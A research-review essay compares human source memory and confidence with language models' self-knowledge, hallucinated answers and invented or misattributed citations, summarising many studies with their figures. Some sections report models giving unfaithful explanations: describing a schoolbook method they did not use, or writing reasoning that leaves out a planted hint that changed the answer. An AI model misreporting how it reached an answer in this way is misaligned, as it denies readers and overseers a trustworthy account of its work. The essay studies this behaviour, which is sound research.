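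Participants therefore gave a "remember" judgment for about 72% of their "old" responses, whether right or wrong, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio was about 1.2 when they had done arithmetic instead of trying to recall the list, and 2.6 in Donaldson's collection of ordinary recognition experiments. Participants hardly ever claimed to remember new words unrelated to the lists, so their reports still helped identify errors on those words. But the reports failed on errors that the lists suggested, much as the feeling of knowing failed on Koriat's misleading questions.

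One explanation is that people treat the experience of remembering as proof that they are right. Windsor, Dering and Donaldson (2026), in *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, showed students photographs of natural scenes and then asked them to pick the familiar one from each of 36 pairs. The 64 students analysed rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and said whether they remembered the picture. Their confidence averaged 63 when they remembered it and 28 when they did not, a larger gap than the one between right answers (50) and wrong answers (41). Remembering accounted for 32.8% of the variation in confidence from one choice to the next, and being right accounted for 2.1%.

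The gap between those percentages exaggerates the problem. Someone who guesses between two pictures is right half the time, and the students were right only 62% of the time overall, so many of their correct choices were lucky guesses that deserved no confidence. To judge what a report of remembering adds to confidence, it is more useful to compare choices made with similar confidence. Over the whole test, the choices students said they remembered were not significantly more accurate than others made with the same confidence. When the two pictures looked alike, however, the most confident choices were right 80% of the time if students said they remembered and 58% if they did not.

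A second study avoided lucky guesses by measuring how close people came to the right answer. Participants saw a cross on a circle, followed by a photograph. When they saw the photograph again later, they had to put the cross back where it had been. People who remembered the photograph more vividly tended to place the cross more accurately (a correlation of 0.39), but vividness was much more strongly related to their confidence about the location (0.74).

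Other people can also change a witness's reasons. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed participants a security video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him. Everyone picked an innocent man. The experimenter told some of them that they had identified the suspect. These participants later reported more certainty, a better view and closer attention than the others did. The remark could not have improved their view of the video, so it must have changed how they described it.

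Feedback raises witnesses' confidence after both correct and false identifications, according to *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*. In work published in 2024, Grabman, Ian Dobbins and Chad Dodson compared human evaluators with software that judges witnesses' accuracy from their words. The classifiers generally separated accurate from inaccurate witnesses at least as well as people did, but they overestimated the accuracy of witnesses who had received feedback. Praising a chatbot's answer may have a similar effect, because the praise becomes part of the text from which the model then writes its reasons.

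### Errors that a model recalls like facts

A language model can make an error much like falsely remembering "sleep". Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which helps a model answer correctly that he worked there but could also lead it to answer that he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the false answer an associated hallucination and contrasts it with an unassociated hallucination, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of somebody about whom the model has learned almost nothing.

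The researchers had two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort the errors, they blocked information about the subject of the sentence from reaching the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. They classed an error as associated if the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

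When a small model like Llama recalls a fact, its early layers gather information about the subject, its middle layers pass that information on, and its later layers pick out the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn. The disruptions affected associated errors and correct answers in nearly the same way, but had much less effect on unassociated errors. Some similarity was inevitable because the researchers had used one of these disruptions to define the groups, but the other disruptions, which were a more independent test, showed the same pattern.

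The usual ways of detecting errors then worked on only one of the groups, as these AUROC values for Llama show.

| Cue | True answers against unassociated errors | True answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the final activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Answer probability and popularity did no better than chance on associated errors. Agreement between repeated answers also did poorly. The classifier did somewhat better, so the activations still contained a little information about truth.

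Training Llama to decline questions was also much less effective for associated errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained it on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors. It refused questions it had previously answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the questions that led to such errors.

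The argument for the second view is that a stated reason draws on the same associations as the answer. A model that incorrectly gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago can add that he taught law there, represented part of the city in the Illinois senate and met his wife there. These facts are true, and a reader could easily mistake them for support. Researchers at Anthropic found a similar error in 2025 when they traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers attributed this to the familiar name switching off the model's usual tendency to respond "I don't know".

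However, Cheang and colleagues did not ask their models to justify any answers. A model might generate more detail about Obama and Hawaii than about Obama's supposed birth in Chicago, even if it produced both answers in the same way. The experiment shows why stated reasons could fail to distinguish associated errors from correct answers, but it did not test whether they do.

### A model's view of itself and an outsider's view

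Nisbett and Wilson's test, whether a report is more accurate than an observer's guess, can also be applied to language models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of them would get right on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When the predictor could see the model's answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, even those Llama had written. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%.

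To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the answers and asked for a prediction from the question alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. A predictor that always said "correct" would have done about as well as either model, and two predictors that had learned very little would also have tied. The comparison with visible answers is more convincing because Llama judged its own answers less accurately than an outsider did.

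The result also suggests that some of the information about correctness found earlier in small models' activations may only be about how hard the question is. If so, another model's activations would contain it too.

If a model has no private information about its own accuracy, a reader can't learn more from its reasons than a well-informed outsider could work out. The reasons could still help a reader who can't judge how hard the question is, but they would add little for an organisation that could check the answer with a stronger model.

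### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by looking inside the model. In the same 2025 work, the Anthropic team examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition in whatever way reduced its errors during training.

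The explanation was unfaithful, but the answer was right and the steps were valid, so a reader who followed them would have checked the sum properly. The Anthropic team could trace this calculation because it was small and they had access to the model's internal workings.

Another method is to add something to the prompt that may influence the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint was longer on average than reasoning that did.

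Although these models wrote their reasons before their final answers, the reasons may not have produced the answers, because something else in the question, such as a hint, can determine the answer first. If the hint is wrong, a model may write a full argument for a false answer. A mistaken belief mentioned in a user's question could have the same effect.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models to compare two things, then separately asked the reverse question. For example, they might ask whether one place lies south of another, and then whether the second lies south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. One of the two answers must be false, so in these pairs a coherent argument was not a reliable sign that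 the answer was true. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of cases, but the rate was much lower in stronger models of the time, at 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These low rates do not rule out other errors, because a model that relies on the same false fact both times will answer consistently.

### Evidence for some self-knowledge

The main reply to this view is that models have some access to their internal states, even if they often explain themselves badly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding the pattern of activity for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. He told the model that he might be injecting a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. The models rarely reported an injection when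 there had been none.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to reality monitoring. He put an out-of-place word into a model's answer, as though the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's concept to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and could give a reason for choosing it. So its judgment depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the reason was made up, since the model had not chosen the word.

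Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not yet show introspection in a strong sense. For that, a model would need access to something that an outsider can't infer from the input, and would need to represent its own state as such. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number becomes too large, which would often be correct without involving any reflection.

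Singh and colleagues repeated Lindsey's injection experiment with open models, because people outside Anthropic cannot alter the activations of the Claude models Lindsey used. They added a condition in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could often distinguish an injection from a normal trial, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual without identifying what had changed.

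Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that used only the words of the input did as well as the models, so the models did not need to use their activations to make the predictions. Singh and colleagues say that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not claim that models lack it.

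They also describe studies with better controls. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained on the same information. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly selected ways, and the models could then report the weights accurately. These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, because a model may be able to predict what it will say, as Binder's did, without being able to predict whether its answer will be true, as Xiao's had to.

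Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) tests metacognition through models' behavior, without using self-reports. In one of its games, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, so a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong will score better by handing over those questions. Ackerman found that recent models make some use of their own confidence in this way, though the ability is weak and varies with the situation. Liu and colleagues contrast this study with others that found models far from able to give useful confidence judgments.

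A model may pass on the questions it would get wrong and still explain its choices badly. However, a cue to accuracy doesn't have to involve introspection in the sense Singh and colleagues require. Even if a model can only detect that something is unusual, its reasons could be informative if its false answers are unusual more often than its true ones.

### Reasons as symptoms

A model's stated reason can be informative in two ways. It can correctly describe where the answer came from. Even if it doesn't, it can help predict whether the answer is true if whatever led the model to give that reason also helped it answer correctly.

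Pauses can be a sign of error in eyewitness memory. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) showed 56 people a film of a staged assault and interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. Half of them wrote down their memories four times in between. The researchers compared 6,238 correct statements with 2,050 incorrect ones. Delays and hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" predicted errors in both interviews, even among people who had repeatedly written down their memories, but the repetition made people more confident in their incorrect memories. Because a pause doesn't describe anything, it can predict an error whether or not the witness understands how memory works. The classifiers that Seale-Carlisle and colleagues trained likewise didn't depend on the witnesses' explanations being faithful.

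The wording of a model's answer can likewise help predict whether the answer is right. Xiao and colleagues compared predictors that were given only the question and the letter the model had chosen with predictors that were given its whole response, typically a paragraph or more. The wording of the response contributed substantially to the predictions. Some of the benefit may have come from detecting mistakes in the argument rather than from picking up on its style, but in either case the explanation could have helped even if it did not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

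Reasons could therefore predict accuracy even if they do not describe how the model reached its answer. The better argument for the second view is that a reason is evidence only of what produced it. If a specific, well-connected reason shows that a model knows a lot about the subject, it should help to distinguish true answers from errors about subjects the model hardly knows. It should be much less useful for detecting associated errors, because the model knows a lot about the subject in those cases too.

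The figures from Cheang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much stated reasons could help a reader. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were true, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Suppose the reasons were bad for every unassociated error and good for every other answer. A reader who accepted only the answers with good reasons would then be right 79% of the time instead of 52%. Popularity could not explain this large improvement, because all the subjects are popular. The other 21% of the accepted answers would be false, with reasons as good as those for the true ones.

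Real reasons would presumably do worse than this. The probability of the answer already separates true answers from unassociated errors fairly well, so for a reader who can see that probability, reasons would add most if true answers came with some detail that associated errors lacked, such as the name of the Honolulu hospital where Obama was born.

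## The view that models lack source memory but can be trained to have it

The title of a document that gives Obama's birthplace would help a reader even more than the name of the hospital, because the reader could look the document up. On a third view, language models can rarely name the right document because ordinary training never requires them to connect a fact with its source, but different training could teach them to.

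People can have a similar condition, called source amnesia, in which they remember a fact but not where or when they learned it. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, compares language models with a more extreme case, the patient K.C., who kept much of his general knowledge after an accident but could not remember any event from his own life. If models have a similar condition, their failure to name a source is no reason to doubt an answer, and any source they do name is weak evidence that the answer is true unless they have learned which source goes with which fact.

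### Who supplied the word

The most direct test of source memory in ordinary models concerns conversations, not training text. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a task that psychologists use with people. Sometimes a model received a pair of words and had to copy the second, and sometimes it received only the first and had to supply the second. It then had to label the second word as provided or its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

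When asked immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. This took no memory, because the words were still in their context. They made more mistakes about the words they had received, mostly because of copying errors. A model that wrote down a different word tended to identify that word as its own, which was arguably correct.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked where the words had come from. They correctly identified the source of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is mostly due to the models' tendency to answer "external". When they received no feedback, they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Llama 3.3 70B could tell the two kinds of word apart fairly well, but most of the other models barely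 could. People make the same kind of mistake on these word pairs, often remembering a word they came up with as one they were shown.

The models' confidence ratings did not help identify their errors. Within a conversation, ratings on the six-point scale were on average only 0.001 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They depended mainly on which model was answering. When given feedback after each answer on whether it was correct, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly better at the shorter version of the task, but its confidence then had an AUROC of 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. With the same feedback, Gemma 3 12B began to give the wrong answer more often than the right one.

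Even this task was easier in one respect than remembering where a fact came from, because a model could in principle have looked back at the earlier turns of the conversation, whereas it can't look back at its training text. The exception is if the conversation had exceeded the software's default length limit, which Ranjan and colleagues left unchanged.

Chauvet also tested memory for words in a prompt, using a method that Endel Tulving and Michael Watkins developed in 1975 to test people. Chauvet gave Mistral 7B sixteen words in small batches, pairing each word with an associated word or a rhyme, and then tested recall using new associated words and new rhymes as cues. When the model had learned a word with an associated word, it recalled the word from a different associated word 49% of the time and from a rhyme 11% of the time. The figures for people were 52% and 45%. Many of the model's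 errors were words that were strongly associated with the cue but weren't on the list.

Chauvet suggests that language models may be unable or barely able to identify the source of what they recall. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the model was never asked for a source. Poor rhyming could also explain much of the result, since a language model that had to supply rhymes for the experiment got them wrong.

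### Reading and recalling

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and then cite them. If one of those documents was also in the training text, the model may be repeating what it learned in training without using the retrieved copy, and the answer would look the same either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in the title of their paper, *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

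A model's citation does not show whether its answer came from the passages it was given or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models on passages in which a particular value had been replaced throughout, so an answer with the original value must have come from memory. The four models with at least three billion parameters attached a citation to 187 of 199 such answers (94%) and to 1,336 of 1,402 answers taken from the passages (95%). Every citation on a remembered answer pointed to a passage that gave a different value.

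The models' activations may be more informative than their citations. Yu and colleagues ran nine models with and without each of 250 short Wikipedia passages in the prompt, and recorded how each passage changed the activations. A classifier then used these changes to judge whether the passage had been in the training text. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage.

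However, the classifier may have detected differences in date or style rather than whether the model had trained on a passage. The passages that counted as training text came from before March 2017, and the others came from after February 2018. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) warns that a detector can score well on sets like these by picking up such differences. Yu and colleagues showed that differences in topic did not explain their result, but that check does not rule out differences in date.

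On another benchmark, their method did no better than chance, which they attribute to the two sets of passages having different origins. But different origins would normally make the sets easier to tell apart, so the failure is also consistent with a classifier that had been relying on dates. They acknowledge that the method cannot prove which source a model used for any single output.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) controlled more directly whether a model was reading or recalling. They picked out names in Wikipedia passages and checked which ones each of three small models could supply without the passage. For each model, they deleted the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left the others in for it to read.

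A simple classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished names the model had recalled from names it had read, with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the words of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so telltale words alone don't explain the activation classifier's higher score. The activation classifier also worked on two other sets of questions without further training, but its score fell to 0.72 when the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage.

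The models were often wrong when they used the wrong source. Their error rate rose by up to about 70% when they needed to rely on memory but used an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when they needed the passage but relied on memory. They also made many errors while using the right source.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would be useless for closed-book answers. The model has no passage to read, so every answer comes from memory, whether it is a fact the model learned or a name it made up.

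### What one document leaves behind

To remember where it learned a fact, a model would need some trace of the document. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of a trace there is. They repeated the last part of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, including one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs.

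Training a model on a document once made the document's text more probable to the model on average, but rarely by enough to identify the document. It was much easier to detect that the model had been trained on a whole collection. A statistical test needed only 13 pairs to do so 80% of the time. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* compares two families of models trained on the same sentences different numbers of times and reports a similarly small effect. A model might therefore be more likely to correctly identify medical journals as the source of a fact than to identify the specific article.

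Both studies looked only at probabilities, and activations may again contain more information. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar sets of information about named entities, one after another. A classifier could then tell from the activations whether the model had learned about an entity early or late. It was right about 90% of the time, even for entities it had not seen before. The difference in activations did not seem to come from the model's confidence.

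After some further training, the model could itself report, with about 80% accuracy, the stage at which it had learned about an entity. This is the best support for the idea that a model keeps some information about when it learned something and can be trained to report it. But a stage is a very coarse kind of source, and ordinary training mixes documents together instead of presenting them in six separate stages.

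Nobody appears to have asked language models for remember/know judgments about facts from their training, so there is no model counterpart to the likelihood ratio of 2.6 for people who "remember" a word. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), one of the two closest studies, trained models on documents about particular topics and asked them to list everything they knew about one topic. Sufficiently large models recalled about the right amount, whether the information came from one document or several.

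*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes models that could recognise an answer among several options but could not produce it, and compares this to people's feeling of knowing. This happened with reversed questions, such as "What did Coster and Hevesy discover?" instead of "Who discovered hafnium?" Neither study asked a model whether it recollected a source or just knew the fact.

### Learning a fact together with its source

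In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model facts and their sources together. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four of them, such as where they were born or worked, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's label joined the first three letters of the people's surnames, so a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the label "bro-goo-aus-joh".

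The researchers first trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents together with their labels. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the right label after each answer. They tested it on the other half, where it had been trained on the facts and labels but not on citing them. Whenever it generated a label, the software allowed only labels that existed.

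The model's ability to cite documents depended heavily on where the label appeared in the text. If the label appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could hardly cite documents it had not practised citing. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had connected the label with the document as a whole, not with each fact in it. When the label followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. A single label at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the label. The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time.

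The question contains a surname that is also part of the label, so the model could have been guessing. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The ten most likely labels for one question hardly overlapped with the ten for the other.

In another experiment, the document labels were random eight-digit numbers, which nobody could work out from a question. The model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. A random guess would succeed about once in 100,000 tries, so the model must have learned which facts belonged to which documents.

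### Real documents and their titles

The invented documents made the task simple, because every fact had one source and one standard wording. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a collection of fictional documents that the models could not have seen before. Together, the sources came to about 392 million tokens, and each document's title served as its label.

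In the simplest method, passive indexing, the model reads each stretch of text with the document's title at the end. Active indexing adds practice in going from source to fact and from fact to source. The model learns the first from questions that name a document and ask about something in it, such as how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is connected to the director Jack Arnold's career, according to the document "Jack Arnold (director)". It learns the second from answers that combine several documents and give a title after each claim.

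Other language models wrote this practice material, which was seven times as long as the original documents. The model then learned from about 5,000 examples to answer ordinary questions with citations. As in the earlier study, the software restricted each citation to a title in the collection.

The results for questions about scientific papers show how large the gap can be between knowing a fact and knowing its source. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that name the paper the question was based on.

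| Model and training | Answer accuracy | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, practice with citations only | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passive indexing | 65.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, active indexing | 66.6 | 32.6 |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had the highest accuracy on the science questions but never cited the right paper. The comparison with Qwen is unfair to GPT-4.1, which could write any title, while Qwen could choose only from real ones. A different paper that supported the answer would also have counted as wrong, so its citation score of 0.0 does not mean that GPT-4.1 invented all its references. Its accuracy score may be too high, since GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own. On questions based on Wikipedia, where an article's title is often just the name of its subject, 23.0% of its citations were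 correct.

The two indexed versions of Qwen allow a fairer comparison. Active indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6%, while accuracy rose by less than one point. Before this training, the model answered science questions about as accurately but could almost never name the source, much like a person with source amnesia.

The model could again have used the topic to guess, because a title usually describes what a document is about. Huang and colleagues tested this with a model trained only on the fictional documents. They ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar in meaning they were to each question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average, and in more than 90% of cases at least one wrong title was more similar. The model cited the right document 55.9% of the time when its title was among the most similar, and 40.0% of the time in a group where the correct titles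 ranked 761st on average. Guessing from the topic therefore helped, but it can't explain most of the correct citations.

Memorising a title also doesn't ensure that a model can use it. After active indexing, a model could identify a fictional document's title 95.2% of the time when it saw the complete document, but only 54.2% of the time when it saw just a question and its own answer. After passive indexing with many repetitions, the figures were 74.6% and 6.0%.

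These results come from small models and a small collection. Precision on the science questions rose from 20.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 34.8% for one with 14 billion. Performance also kept improving as the researchers added practice material, but even their best models gave the wrong citation for most science questions. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens, and Huang and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the method would keep working at that scale.

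It is also unclear whether this training always gives a model memory for its sources. It does for the fictional documents, since the model can't have learned those facts anywhere else. But Qwen had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts before it practised with the titles, so the article it cites for one of them supports the fact but may not be where Qwen learned it. A reader can still use the citation to check the answer, but it may not show how the model came to give that answer.

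### Correct citations and correct answers

Neither study reports whether answers with the right citation are more often true than answers with the wrong one. Khalifa and colleagues scored citations only for correct answers, so they could not have found out. Huang and colleagues scored answers and citations separately, but a few of their other figures allow a rough estimate.

They examined a 7-billion-parameter model with active indexing on the fictional documents, and found that 6.2% of its responses combined the right citation with a wrong answer. Citation precision on these documents was 24.4% for the model trained on the whole collection and 46.7% for the one trained on the fictional documents alone. Depending on which model they examined, between an eighth and a quarter of the correct citations came with wrong answers. Overall, 68% of the first model's answers about these documents were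 wrong, so correct citations probably tended to accompany correct answers.

Fictional documents are a favourable case because only one document contains each answer. Results were less encouraging for trivia questions about Wikipedia. A small Llama model cited the right article 59.6% of the time but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly, so at least 42% of its correct citations came with wrong answers. This can happen if the question itself suggests the article. A model asked who discovered hafnium can cite the article "Hafnium" whether it correctly credits Coster and Hevesy or wrongly credits Urbain.

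Individual answers also show that the quality of an answer can differ from the quality of its citations. When asked why so many drugs cause a dry mouth, one model cited relevant documents for every claim but never gave a reason. When asked why online communities decline as they grow, it gave a good answer but cited a document about the far right in Canada.

A reader also can't tell whether a citation is correct without looking it up. If the software allows only real titles, every citation names a real document, so the presence of a citation doesn't indicate whether the answer is true. Readers also lose the invented references that might have warned them. Such a model may be useful mainly because it directs readers to a document they can check, which is much better evidence than the citation itself.

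### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations about citations from ordinary models. If stated reasons track accuracy, an answer with a genuine and relevant reference should be more likely to be true. If models compose their reasons after the answer, they could find such a reference just as easily for a false answer. If models lack source memory, a reference should provide little evidence that the answer is true until the models have been trained to connect facts with their sources.

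The views also differ on whether true answers come with more specific and coherent explanations than associated errors do. Training a model to name documents would not settle this, because a model can cite the right document and still explain its answer badly.

The last disagreement is about whether models' reasons become more informative when developers reward models for giving them. Supporters of teaching models to cite assume that practice will have this effect. But if reasons are informative only because they are a by-product of what a model has learned, rewarding them could teach the model to give equally good reasons for answers it has made up.

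## Whether a genuine citation goes with a true fact

The disagreement about citations should be the easiest of the three to settle, because anyone can look up a reference. Researchers have checked tens of thousands of references that models gave from memory, but they have seldom checked whether the facts beside those references were true. A full check would establish that the cited work exists, that its details are right, that it supports the claim, and that the claim is true.

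### Four links

The hafnium question shows how each link can fail.

| What fails | Discoverer named | Work cited |
|---|---|---|
| The work exists | Coster and Hevesy | An article with an invented title |
| Its details are right | Coster and Hevesy | Their real article in *Nature*, with the wrong year and Bohr added as a co-author |
| It supports the claim | Coster and Hevesy | Bohr's 1913 paper on the structure of atoms, ten years too early to report the discovery |
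| The claim is true | Urbain | His own 1911 announcement of celtium |

An invented article can't support an answer either, but the answer given with it is still true. The only false answer in the table has a citation with no errors.

A citation can also stop supporting a claim it once supported. In a case from 2014, a Thai woman had died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs. A year later, an amendment added them. A model can therefore cite the section the court relied on and still get the case wrong by applying the later wording.

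Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested 13 open models on Thai law in *NitiBench+*. They gave the models the correct sections, worded either as they were on the day of the decision or as they are now. Where an amendment had changed the rule, the current wording lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points out of 10. Grading only the citations would have missed this loss, because the overlap between the sections the models cited and those the court cited changed by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

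### Asking a model about its own references

One can test the first link without looking anything up. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if Bing found it as an exact phrase. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

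The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had produced. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the work existed and counted how often the model answered yes. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote it in three separate sessions, then had the model estimate how much the three lists of authors overlapped. The indirect method is based on police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for open-ended descriptions, because two witnesses can easily agree on "yes" but are unlikely to make up the same details. When asked who wrote a supposed survey of communication complexity, one model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

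For GPT-4, the indirect method had an AUROC of 0.878, and the best of three direct questions had an AUROC of 0.887. The indirect method did better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two did best for every model. Neither method was very useful for the smallest models.

The indirect method tended to fail on invented titles that resembled real ones. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, then three times named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. This resembles the error of placing Obama's birth in Chicago. The method could also reject a real work when the model knew its title but not its authors.

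Agrawal and colleagues distinguish a grounded statement, which the training text contains, from a correct one. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is grounded, because many texts repeat it, but it is false. Their experiment had no claims attached to the titles, so its results don't show whether a genuine citation goes with a true fact. A model that had read about celtium could attribute the announcement of its discovery to Urbain in every session, even though the announcement was mistaken.

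### How often newer models invent references

Newer models invent fewer references, but the rate depends heavily on the kind of reference they are asked for. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that the researchers could not find in four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The task was hard because in 50 of the passages the missing reference had itself been a published fabrication, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

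Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of all its responses, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. All but one of the other models declined less than 3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

The second link often failed even when the first held. Topaz and colleagues examined 7,581 references that cited a real paper with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those that named individual authors. Typically the first author was right and the model had made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus gave the right authors for 78.7% of them and Sonnet for 28.7%. This is a problem for the indirect method, because a model that identifies a real paper but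 makes up its co-authors will give a different list each time.

Small errors also add up over a whole reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash was correct on 88.9% of individual fields, such as the venue or volume, but on only 53.6% of complete entries.

References to statutes are different. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues had models answer from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692, while the worst small open model invented 53%. The sequential numbering of sections may partly explain the low rates, because almost any plausible number within a real law belongs to a real section. But a real section may not be the relevant one, and on the same scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the sections cited from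 memory and those the court cited was between 0.26 and 0.60 for the large providers' models.

If a model never invents references, its references exist whether the fact is true or false, so a reference's existence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same holds when software allows only real titles. In both cases, only the later links can give any information about whether the fact is true.

### Repetition and agreement

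Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited 69,557 citations by ten models in four fields. The models were small or mid-sized and did not include the leading ones of the time. The share of invented citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

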